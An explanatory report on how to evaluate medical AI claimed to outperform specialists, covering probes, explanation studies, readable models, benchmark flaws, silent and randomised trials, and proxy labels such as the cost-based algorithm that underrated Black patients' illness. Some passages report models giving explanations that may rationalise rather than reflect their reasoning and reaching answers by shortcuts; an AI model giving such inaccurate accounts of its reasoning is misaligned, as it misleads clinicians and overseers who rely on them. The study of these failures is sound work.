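Researchers can also examine the system's calculations directly instead of relying on its explanation. As a neural network processes a patient's record, it turns the record into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. Researchers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to detect a familiar fact from these numbers, such as whether the patient has kidney failure. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the numbers, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can alter the numbers that carry the information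 and see whether the recommendation changes.

Probing a model's internals gets closer to the source of its advice than reading the explanation it prints. But it requires access that a hospital renting a commercial system may not have. Afolabi and colleagues could test their three commercial models only from outside. A probe also finds only what researchers thought to look for. If the system outperforms specialists because it has learned a pattern that medicine has no name for, researchers might locate the numbers responsible and still be unable to tell the specialist what they mean.

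### What explanations do to the people who read them

Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it helped doctors notice bad advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 medical students in China, who made 3,855 decisions about which of five drugs to prescribe. The students gave each drug a probability, saw advice from GPT-4o and then revised their estimates. The advice was right about 73 percent of the time, and only some students saw reasons for it.

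| Average probability given to the correct drug after advice | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI wrong, student right at first | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| AI right, student wrong at first | 74.6% | 88.4% |

The explanations made the students follow the AI more closely, whether it was right or wrong. The students gained 3.3 percentage points overall because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size, explanations would help on average with any system that was right more than about 44 percent of the time.

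That average offers the specialist little reassurance. If the system is wrong about hydrocortisone, she is in the same position as the students who started with the right drug, whose scores fell another 14.4 points when they were given persuasive reasons. If the system is right, the same reasons might help her change her mind. Nothing in the experiment suggests that she could tell from the wording which situation she was in. Seeing probabilities might not protect her either. When the AI was wrong, reasons lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if the advice came with probabilities and by 3.1 points if it didn't, though the smaller drop could be due to chance.

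Clinical experience seems to help people judge an AI's explanations. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The study, by researchers at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Zewe's article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people tended to believe a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The physicians caught the AI's mistakes and did best when they saw its prediction without an explanation. But lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had to list possible skin diseases, so expertise may not account for the whole difference.

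*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw its standard output, a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its steps, getting 80 percent of the cases right instead of 75. On cases where its accuracy was the same in every format, the step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30 percent of the time in either format, so the reasoning apparently neither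 misled them nor helped them catch the error.

Heat maps have done little better as explanations. In a study that JAMA published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and predictions from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 without. According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, the explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". A heat map over the wrong part of the lung helps only a clinician who recognises the mistake. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

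*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing an AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5 percent, but that further increase could easily be due to chance.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned of this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Afolabi and colleagues cite them for the danger that an explanation makes a model seem to reason as a person would when it is using a crude shortcut, so that people trust it too much. Later evidence on heat maps has largely supported them. The evidence on written reasons is more mixed, since lay people and students followed bad advice more readily, while physicians and radiologists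 mostly did not. Ghassemi also helped to lead the dermatology study, so that study is not entirely independent support. None of these experiments gives good evidence that explanations help experts recognise when an AI is wrong, which is what the specialist would need from them.

A hospital could test how its own doctors respond to the system's explanations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* offers a suitable design. Intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, deciding some cases without help, some with information from other clinicians, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice plus a score for each input. A hospital using this design could make the advice wrong in some cases and count how often the explanation helped a doctor notice. It could also have doctors commit to a decision before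 they see the system's, since Zewe reports that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis.

### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would make that model unnecessary, and one that didn't would sometimes be wrong about what the model does.

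A readable model for hydrocortisone might be a scorecard that adds points for the noradrenaline dose, the lactate, the patient's age and a few other measurements. The specialist could add up the score herself and see which item decided the result. If the scorecard included the ward code, she would see it and could ask for it to be removed.

Rudin denies that simple models are generally less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. By Blackman and Veerapen's account, her side holds that many complex models score well because they fit the benchmark data too closely, and that a constrained model may perform more consistently on other data. Her case is strongest for tables of measurements that already mean something to a doctor, such as blood pressure or age, where a carefully built simple model can often match a complex one. It is much weaker for X-rays, free-text notes and long sequences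 of events. For example, a scorecard can't usefully add up the pixels of a chest X-ray, because no single pixel means anything by itself.

Developers can sometimes split the work between a neural network that turns the X-ray into named findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and a scorecard that combines those findings with the blood tests. A radiologist could then check each finding against the image, though nobody could follow how the network arrived at it. This arrangement loses any information in the image that the findings leave out.

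So the accuracy lost by using a readable model has to be measured, and hospitals should insist on it. Developers could build a readable model and an opaque one, then compare them on patients whose data was not used to build either. If they perform equally well, the hospital has no good reason to choose the opaque one. If the opaque one is better, the difference is what is given up to have a model that people can read. If one more patient in every 200 would survive with the opaque model, few patients would accept that loss to have a readable scorecard.

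A specialist may also be able to read a model without being able to check it. The rule from the first section about rising sodium and falling temperature fits on one line, but the specialist would have no way of knowing whether it was true.

### Citations to guidelines

Some systems now support their advice with references that a doctor can look up. Zohny, in *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?*, discusses AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and plans their care. AMIE sets out its reasoning and cites sources such as the guidelines of NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatment. In a blinded study with simulated patients, reviewers judged that 89 to 93 percent of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines, compared with 75 to 81 percent of those made by primary care physicians. Zohny thinks such a system is in some ways more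 transparent than doctors, who rely heavily on intuition and may not know why they reached a decision.

Zohny is right that a doctor's explanation of her own reasoning may also be a rationalisation. A system has an advantage he doesn't mention: engineers can run it a thousand times on slightly different versions of the same patient, which nobody can do with a specialist. But this advantage comes from testing the system, not from the reasons it gives. Zohny concedes that AMIE's reasoning may partly be justification after the fact, and suggests giving more weight to the citations because people can verify them.

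Suppose the hypothetical system cites the 2026 Surviving Sepsis guideline. The specialist can check that the guideline exists, contains the cited passage and applies to patients like hers. These checks are worth doing because they would expose a fabricated reference or a recommendation meant for children. The guideline only suggests corticosteroids, so the citation would confirm that doctors may reasonably make exceptions, but not that this man should be an exception or that the guideline influenced the system's advice.

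The difficulty is greater for a superhuman system than for an ordinary one. When the system's advice agrees with the guideline, the citation supports advice that the specialist could have found for herself, but when its advice is better than the guideline's, there is no passage to cite. Scoring systems by their agreement with guidelines, as AMIE's reviewers did, would even count the better advice as a mistake.

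## How to judge the claim that a system is better than specialists

Most studies comparing AI with doctors have used tasks that are easier to measure than real care, such as exam questions, written cases, actors pretending to be ill, and the records of past patients. Very few have run an AI alongside live care or tracked what happened to the patients afterwards. The further a study is from real care, the more ways a system can do well in it without being able to help real patients.

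### Examination questions

An exam question describes a patient in a few lines and offers several answers, one of them marked correct. A model that gets many such questions wrong probably lacks the knowledge to advise anyone, but a high score is less informative. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies how to test AI, points out in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how well even human doctors perform. In a review the article cites, only 5 percent of the studies that tested language models in health care used real patient data.

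A model may also have seen the questions before, because its training text can include published questions with their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it lets a model recall an answer it could not have worked out. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a dispute about it. A 2026 paper in Nature Medicine found that general models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat specialised medical tools on popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the losing tools, replied that general models had already seen such questions. It also complained that one of its answers was marked down by 20 percent on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark, for lacking a particular email header. OpenEvidence had an obvious interest in making these criticisms, and had itself advertised a perfect score on the US licensing examination. But the paper's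 peer reviewers had raised a related worry, that the benchmarks, the scoring rules and the models share the same institutions and methods, and the researchers added a third test in response.

Even on unfamiliar questions, a model can be right for the wrong reason. In stress tests published in Nature Medicine in 2026, models reached correct answers by shortcuts. For example, a model might have learned that when an exam question mentions a rash after a hike, the answer is nearly always Lyme disease, and ignore everything else about the patient. Researchers can expose such shortcuts by deleting clinical details, as in the tests of written reasoning.

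A badly designed test can also make a system look worse than it is. Kucharski describes headlines, prompted by a paper in Nature Health, that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52 percent of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team objected that the researchers had made the model choose one answer after a single message, and that about 85 percent of the underestimates came from one scenario. When OpenAI let the model reply freely, its replies included requests for more information in over 80 percent of those cases. OpenAI was defending its own product, but a group at Macquarie University made a similar argument.

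SCT-Bench has 750 questions that come closer to the specialist's problem in the invented case. Each asks how a new finding should change an earlier opinion. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, notes that a model with a near-perfect score on ordinary multiple-choice questions may still do poorly on these.

### Written cases

A written case is longer than an examination question, and the doctor or model answers in free text. In one 2024 trial, GPT-4 scored 92 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians working without it scored 74 percent. The trial used only six cases, which had been edited to remove the contradictions and irrelevant complaints common in real charts.

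Microsoft's researchers built a benchmark to test the fact-finding that such cases leave out. It begins with the patient's first complaint. A doctor or an AI then asks questions, orders tests, sees each result and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. The company's Diagnostic Orchestrator does this with several AI agents that challenge one another's conclusions, like a panel of physicians. Science published the results in October 2026. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the Orchestrator correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1 percent for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency admissions, which were more ordinary cases, it scored 80.3 percent and the physicians 46.8 percent. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at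 Diagnosing* reports that the tests the Orchestrator chose would have cost a third to a half as much as those the physicians chose.

The "four times" in the headline depends on which physicians are counted. SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* points out that it holds only against physicians who had no reference works and scored 22 percent. Those who could look things up scored 36 percent, so the Orchestrator was a little more than twice as accurate as they were. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced an earlier version of the Orchestrator in 2025. Medical Economics notes that the 21 physicians in that comparison had no textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. If reference works add 14 percentage points, calling a colleague might add more.

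A bigger weakness is that the physicians were generalists. The journal chooses cases that are hard to diagnose, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient. The study doesn't show whether the Orchestrator would beat the neurologist or haematologist who received the referral.

Contamination is also possible, because the journal's cases are published and may have been in the training data. It probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since the Orchestrator was still more than 33 points ahead on the emergency records, which only registered researchers can obtain.

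### Actors playing patients

Medical schools examine students with actors who play patients, so the students must decide what to ask. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) explains how Google's researchers adapted this examination for AMIE. The actors typed messages to either AMIE or a doctor, without knowing which, and could also send images. An earlier study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, used only text and 159 scenarios. AMIE's first suggestion was the right diagnosis in 78 percent of them, compared with 66 percent for primary care physicians.

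Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) moved from diagnosis to treatment in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. AMIE and 21 primary care physicians handled 100 scenarios of three visits each, with new symptoms and test results arriving between visits. Both sides could consult clinical guidelines. Panels of three specialists graded the plans without knowing who had written them. They judged 95 percent of AMIE's plans and 72 percent of the physicians' plans appropriate after the first visit. After the third visit, the figures were 98 percent for AMIE and 81 percent for the physicians.

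AMIE's largest lead was in precision. The specialists found its treatment recommendations precise enough in 96 percent of first visits and the physicians' in 62 percent. A precise plan specifies the antibiotic, the dose and the number of days, which helps whoever carries it out. But a program can easily write out every detail, while a doctor typing in an unfamiliar chat window may leave out what she would tell a nurse in person. The scenarios also reflected published British guidance, so both AMIE and the physicians could look up much of what they needed.

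Specialists in this study judged the treatment plans but did not compete against AMIE. The study therefore supports the claim that, in specialists' opinion, AMIE plans treatment better than primary care physicians do in a text chat. It can't show whether the treatments would have worked, because the patients were actors who didn't have the illnesses they portrayed.

### Past records

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI system, MIRA, on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of real patients' hospital records. MIRA questioned a second AI that played the patient and answered only from the documented history. MIRA then ordered tests, made a diagnosis and chose treatment. The researchers also gave 311 of the cases to doctors under the same conditions. MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 87.8 percent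 of those 311 cases, four board-certified physicians in 78.1 percent, and a second group of six doctors, four of them still in training, in 71.1 percent.

MIRA got 30 more cases right than the board-certified physicians, which is unlikely to be chance. But every patient had one of only eight diseases, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, and a working emergency department sees far more. The diagnosis counted as correct came from the doctors who first treated these patients, and those doctors had examined them in person. So the physicians' 78.1 percent shows how well they did in the simulation, and physicians at a bedside might do better. The researchers can't rule out that the models had seen MIMIC-IV in training, though they think it unlikely.

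A record also contains only the tests that the original doctors ordered. When MIRA requested any other test, the simulation returned nothing, so even a better test would have given it no information.

Brodeur and colleagues also tested an AI on emergency patients, in a larger set of experiments that Science published in April 2026. They gave o1, an OpenAI model, the written records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital as they stood at three points between arrival and admission. At triage, when staff first decide how urgent a case is, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one close to it for 51 patients (67.1 percent), compared with 42 (55.3 percent) for a physician. If the two scores came from separate groups of patients, the margin of error on the 12-point gap would be about 15 points either way. Comparing the answers patient by patient could narrow it, but 76 patients are too few for a firm conclusion.

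It is also unclear how far the comparison applies to specialists. The headline of KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* refers to emergency doctors, but the article describes them only as two experienced physicians. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, tells the station that o1 would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had been in hospital for a month. Many intensive-care patients have records like that. The researchers also seem to have become more cautious. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) called their paper *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but they dropped "superhuman" from the title of the published version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*.

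| Study | Doctors compared | What they could use | Model and year of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* | Generalists | Reference works | GPT-5, 2025 |
| Liévin and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Clinical guidelines | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024 |
| Ferber and colleagues | Board-certified physicians, none of them specialists in emergency medicine | The same simulated record as the AI | GPT-4o and o1-preview, 2024 |
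| Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, emergency cases | Two experienced physicians | The same written record as the AI | o1, 2024 |

None of these studies compared an AI with the best specialists in the disease concerned, which would be necessary to show that it is "superhuman". In MIRA's case there was a practical reason, since the physicians worked in Germany, which has no separate specialty of emergency medicine.

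Most of the models are also old. Developers had already replaced the models behind MIRA and AMIE when the papers came out in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Microsoft's study is the most current of the four, and its researchers got similar results with the newer GPT-5.5, according to SMARTmania. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models would probably score higher on the same cases, but the old scores can't show whether those models make new kinds of mistake.

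### Counting harmful advice

Every mistake counts equally in an accuracy percentage, however much harm it does. Suppose a specialist is wrong about 10 patients in 100, and each of those 10 needs an extra blood test as a result. A system is wrong about only five, but two of them die because of the mistake. Nobody should prefer the system, even though it is more accurate, because its mistakes do much more harm.

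NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2025, measures harm directly. It uses 100 real cases, spread over ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, and experts supplied 12,747 ratings of how much each would help or hurt. The benchmark counts harm from leaving out something necessary as well as from doing something dangerous. That matters for hydrocortisone, because the system advises withholding a drug. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that advice from the 31 language models in the study could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases.

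That figure is the top of the range, so it doesn't represent every model. A hospital would need the rate for its own system and for its own specialists on the same cases. The other, more generally useful finding is that a model's safety was only moderately correlated with its scores on other AI and medical benchmarks, so a hospital can't infer safety from those scores.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the system on its current patients and records the output without showing it to the people treating them. The hypothetical system could generate advice for every patient with septic shock for six months, for example, while the specialists treated them as usual. This puts no patient at risk from bad advice and prevents the system's forecasts from changing the care they are supposed to predict.

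A silent trial catches faults that tests on past records miss, because it runs the system on live patients. An old record may list a lactate result at the time the nurse drew the blood, even though the laboratory reported it 40 minutes later. A system tested on that record can use the result before it was available, which it can't do with a live patient. The hospital also learns how often the system and its specialists disagree, and about which patients.

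The trial can't show who was right about the treatment, because a patient who dies on hydrocortisone might have died without it as well.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly silent trial of AMIE at a Boston primary care clinic. In the trial, 100 patients each described their complaint to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched each chat and never had to stop one. The doctor who saw the patient received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. The researchers stored AMIE's treatment plans without showing them to the doctor or the patient.

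Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's chart. It was on AMIE's list in 90 percent of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75 percent. Evaluators who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of the diagnoses, or in how appropriate and safe the treatment plans were. The clinic's plans were more practical and gave better value for money.

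AMIE's clear lead over primary care physicians in the study with actors did not reappear with real patients, even though this version ran on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. One reason may be that the clinic's doctors could examine their patients and knew what the clinic could offer. They had also read AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses before making their own, which would have helped them if the list was good. Reading the list might also have made AMIE look more accurate, if a doctor adopted one of its suggestions and wrote it in the chart as the final diagnosis.

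The patients were an easy group in some respects. The clinic's staff had already decided that none needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. They designed the study to test whether AMIE could be used safely in a clinic at all, and a hundred such patients are too few to reveal a rare dangerous error.

### Randomised trials and Ranji's warning

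A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to treatment with or without the system's help. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their recovery rates is due to the system.

In a trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model advised the clinicians. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* reports that clinicians with the AI kept better records of their diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failure, the main outcome the trial was designed to measure, was just as common with the AI as without it.

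Ranji was replying to Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla, who argued in JAMA that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. He accepts that AI performs well in many studies, but says they mostly measure steps in care, such as gathering information, choosing tests or following guidelines. Hospitals have spent decades improving steps like these, hoping for better outcomes. Some turned out to be closely linked to patients' health, but others became standard on weak evidence, and better scores on them did not mean better care. For example, an intensive care unit could measure lactate within an hour in every patient with sepsis, but just as many would die if the results didn't change their treatment.

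The Kenyan result fits his argument, but it has other possible explanations. Many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so advice can make little difference to their outcomes. The clinicians may also have ignored good advice. Kucharski describes an analysis of almost 1,500 visits to Kenyan clinics in which clinicians disregarded just over 60 percent of an AI's suggestions for their notes. The trial therefore measured how clinicians perform with an adviser, not how well the adviser would perform alone. It doesn't refute Emanuel and Khosla, but it undermines any claim that rests on better plans alone.

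So many patients die of septic shock that a trial could detect a real improvement in survival with far fewer people than it would need in most primary care.

### When specialists write the answers

Most of these studies need someone, usually a doctor, to decide which answers are correct. This works well for a system that is worse than specialists, but a better system will be marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with the doctor. Grading against guidelines would have the same problem.

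Suppose a test uses the decisions of a panel of specialists as its answer key. The panel decides whether to give hydrocortisone to each of 100 patients, and is wrong about 15 of them. Another specialist takes the test and is also wrong about 15, and ten of her mistakes are the same as the panel's because she learned from the same textbooks. She agrees with the panel on 80 patients where both are right and ten where both are wrong, so she scores 90. The system is wrong about only five patients, including one of the panel's 15. It agrees with the panel on 81 patients where both are right and one where both are wrong, so it scores 82. The system scores lower than the specialist even though it makes a third as many mistakes, and a perfect system would score only 85.

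A test can still be useful when its answer key comes from a panel of specialists. A panel is often more accurate than any one of its members, so a system that agrees with it more often than individual specialists do may well be better than they are. But the test can't show that the system is better than the panel.

The problem is clearest in SCT-Bench, which scores each answer by how a panel of experts answered. It also affects studies that use hospital records. Ferber and colleagues found that MIRA requested 53.5 percent of the procedures in the hospital's records, compared with 38.3 percent for board-certified physicians, and counted this in MIRA's favour. If one of those procedures was unnecessary, a system that rightly avoided it would lose credit. Kather (2026) accepts in the paper's supplement that the recorded diagnostic steps are only "one of many potential valid trajectories".

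Liévin and colleagues partly avoided the difficulty by having specialists grade finished plans. A specialist can sometimes recognise that a plan is better than the one she would have written, but only if she can check it. The specialist in the invented case has already read the system's advice on hydrocortisone and the reasons for it, and she still thinks the advice is wrong.

### Answers that don't depend on a specialist's opinion

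To show that a system is better than specialists, researchers have to score both against an independent result. For a diagnosis, this can be a later biopsy. If the system classifies a mole as cancerous and the dermatologist considers it harmless, a pathologist can examine the tissue without knowing either diagnosis. The study must include a biopsy of every mole that either of them flags as suspicious. In ordinary care, doctors seldom biopsy moles they consider harmless, so correct warnings that came only from the system would go unconfirmed and look like false alarms.

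Survival can serve the same purpose for forecasts. During a silent trial, the hospital could ask each specialist to write down the patient's chance of dying within 30 days, and compare her figure with the system's. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the patient died and 0 if he lived, and a lower score is better. For a patient who lives, a forecast of 29 percent costs 0.29², or about 0.08, and a forecast of 50 percent costs 0.25. Over several hundred patients, the averages would show who forecasts better. They would not show whether withholding hydrocortisone lowers the risk by 12 points.

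To test whether the system is better than specialists, the hospital would have to decide at random whether doctors follow the system's advice or the specialist's. It could do this most efficiently in cases where the two disagree, because when they agree, the patient gets the same care either way.

If the system's estimates are right, and 29 percent of such patients die when doctors follow its advice and 41 percent when they don't, a trial with about 245 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If specialists disagree with 7 percent of the system's recommendations, as in the earlier example, the hospitals would have to collect about 7,000 recommendations to find 490 disagreements. If the trial instead randomised every patient, including those whose specialists agree with the system, the 12-point benefit would shrink to less than one point across the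 whole group, and the trial would need roughly 100,000 patients.

Those figures assume a large benefit. If the true difference among the disputed patients were only three points, with death rates of 32 and 29 percent, the trial would need about 7,400 disagreements, which would require more than 100,000 recommendations. Proving that a system is slightly better than specialists could therefore take years.

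### A test of medical superintelligence

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* addresses a larger claim than superhuman performance on a single task, since superintelligence usually means being better than experts across a whole field. The comment's supplement reviews eight comparisons between AI and physicians, including those by Liévin, Ferber and Brodeur and their colleagues. It concludes that AI can match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that these results do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care. None of the eight measured whether patients recovered or survived.

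The supplement also lists nine benchmarks, which cover reasoning about a case, reading images, coping with uncertainty, avoiding harm and carrying out tasks in an electronic record. Testing these separately is sensible because a system that is very good at naming rare diseases may still order the wrong dose. But at least six of the nine base their standard on doctors' own reports, ratings or scoring rules, so a system could come first on all six without showing more medical knowledge than the doctors who set the standard.

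A test for a superhuman system would therefore need cases whose answers came from biopsies, survival or randomised treatment. It would also need to compare the system with specialists in the disease who can use the references and colleagues they have at work. Microsoft's next study will meet only part of this standard, because it will involve real patients but still rely on doctors for the answers. According to SMARTmania, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to the Orchestrator directly, and the researchers will compare its results with independent assessments by physicians.

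## What the system is trained to count as a good outcome, and for whom

Scoring a system against deaths or biopsy results avoids relying on doctors' opinions, but developers still decide which outcome matters when they choose the label, the result the system is trained to predict. That choice affects every recommendation the system makes. A system could predict its label better than any human and still give advice that a patient would refuse if he understood what the label left out.

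### Turning an outcome into a number

The hypothetical system is trained to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. Developers like this kind of label because nobody disputes whether a patient has died, the date is usually on record, and the answer comes within a month. But a man who dies on day 31 counts as a success, and a man who spends the rest of his life in a nursing home counts the same as one who goes home.

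An illness can be harder to define than a death. In his slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer uses the example of a heart attack, which a physiologist would define as a blockage in an artery that supplies the heart. A program can only predict a variable in the data, and he asks which variable should represent a heart attack. It might be a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or a particular pattern on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Each would identify a somewhat different group of patients.

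Suppose another team trains a system on the same records as the invented one but chooses a different label, which is whether the patient is alive and living independently a year later. These invented figures describe 100 patients like the man with septic shock:

| State after one year | With hydrocortisone | Without hydrocortisone |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 41 | 29 |
| Died later in the year | 5 | 14 |
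| Alive but dependent on care | 16 | 27 |
| Alive and independent | 38 | 30 |

Hydrocortisone could produce this pattern if it allowed more second infections in the first weeks but also shortened the shock, sparing the survivors' kidneys and muscles. The system trained on 30-day survival advises against the drug because it leads to 41 early deaths rather than 29. The system trained on independent living recommends it because it leads to 38 independent survivors rather than 30. Both forecasts are correct, so greater accuracy would not make the systems agree.

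To choose between them, someone has to say how a dependent life compares with an independent one. Give 1 point for a patient who is independent after a year, 0 for one who has died, and w for one who is alive but dependent. The average scores are

with hydrocortisone: (38 + 16w) / 100

without hydrocortisone: (30 + 27w) / 100

Giving the drug and withholding it are equally good when w, the value of a dependent life relative to an independent one, is 8/11, or about 0.73. The drug is the better choice only for a patient who values a dependent life at less than that. Someone who considers such a life worse than death would give w a negative value, which strengthens the case for the drug.

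Developers could also give pain a weight, but records capture it poorly. A sedated patient can't rate his pain, so developers might use his dose of painkillers instead. That dose also depends on how readily his nurses give painkillers.

Even a recorded death can reflect a doctor's decision as well as the illness. When doctors withdraw treatment they consider futile, the patient's death seems to confirm their judgement. Prince and colleagues warn that AI may worsen this self-fulfilling prophecy by learning from such deaths. If doctors had often stopped treating septic shock in patients over 80, the system would learn that these patients rarely survive, and its forecasts could lead other doctors to stop treatment as well.

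### Whose values decide

The value of w should be the patient's own, but he is unconscious, and most intensive-care patients have left no written instructions. His wife can speak for him, but according to research that Prince and colleagues cite, relatives and other surrogates misjudge a patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases. Written instructions may also be out of date, since some research suggests that only 70 percent of patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay stable over time.

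Software could try to predict a patient's preferences from his age, sex and background. Critics object that this shows what similar people want, which may not be what he wants. Brian Earp and others have proposed a predictor trained on information about the patient himself or on things he has written, but it is still hypothetical.

A simpler remedy is for the system to forecast each row of the table separately. The specialist and the patient's wife could then see that the drug means more early deaths but more independent survivors, and discuss whether the patient would choose it. If the system prints only a recommendation to withhold hydrocortisone, that recommendation already depends on a value of w that nobody at the bedside can see.

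### When cost stood in for illness

Developers often lack data on the outcome they care about, so they train the system on a proxy. For hydrocortisone in septic shock, a tempting proxy is how quickly the shock resolves, because blood pressure is on every chart. But in the CORTICUS and ADRENAL trials, hydrocortisone resolved shock faster without reducing deaths, so a system trained on that proxy could recommend the drug for many patients without saving any of them.

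*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), describes the best-known failure of a proxy in medicine. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for programs that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether to enrol the others who scored above the 55th percentile.

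The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and diabetes at any given score.

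The gap arose because Black patients received less care when they were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers, including transport, work, childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicted this lower spending correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were, so predicting spending more accurately would not have helped.

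To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure is idealised because the simulation used patients' actual health over the year, which an algorithm would have to predict.

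They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. For each model, they looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
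| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The models differed much less in how well they predicted one another's labels, so developers who checked only overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little of the bias against Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a specialist who reviews a system's advice will notice that the system was trained to predict the wrong outcome.

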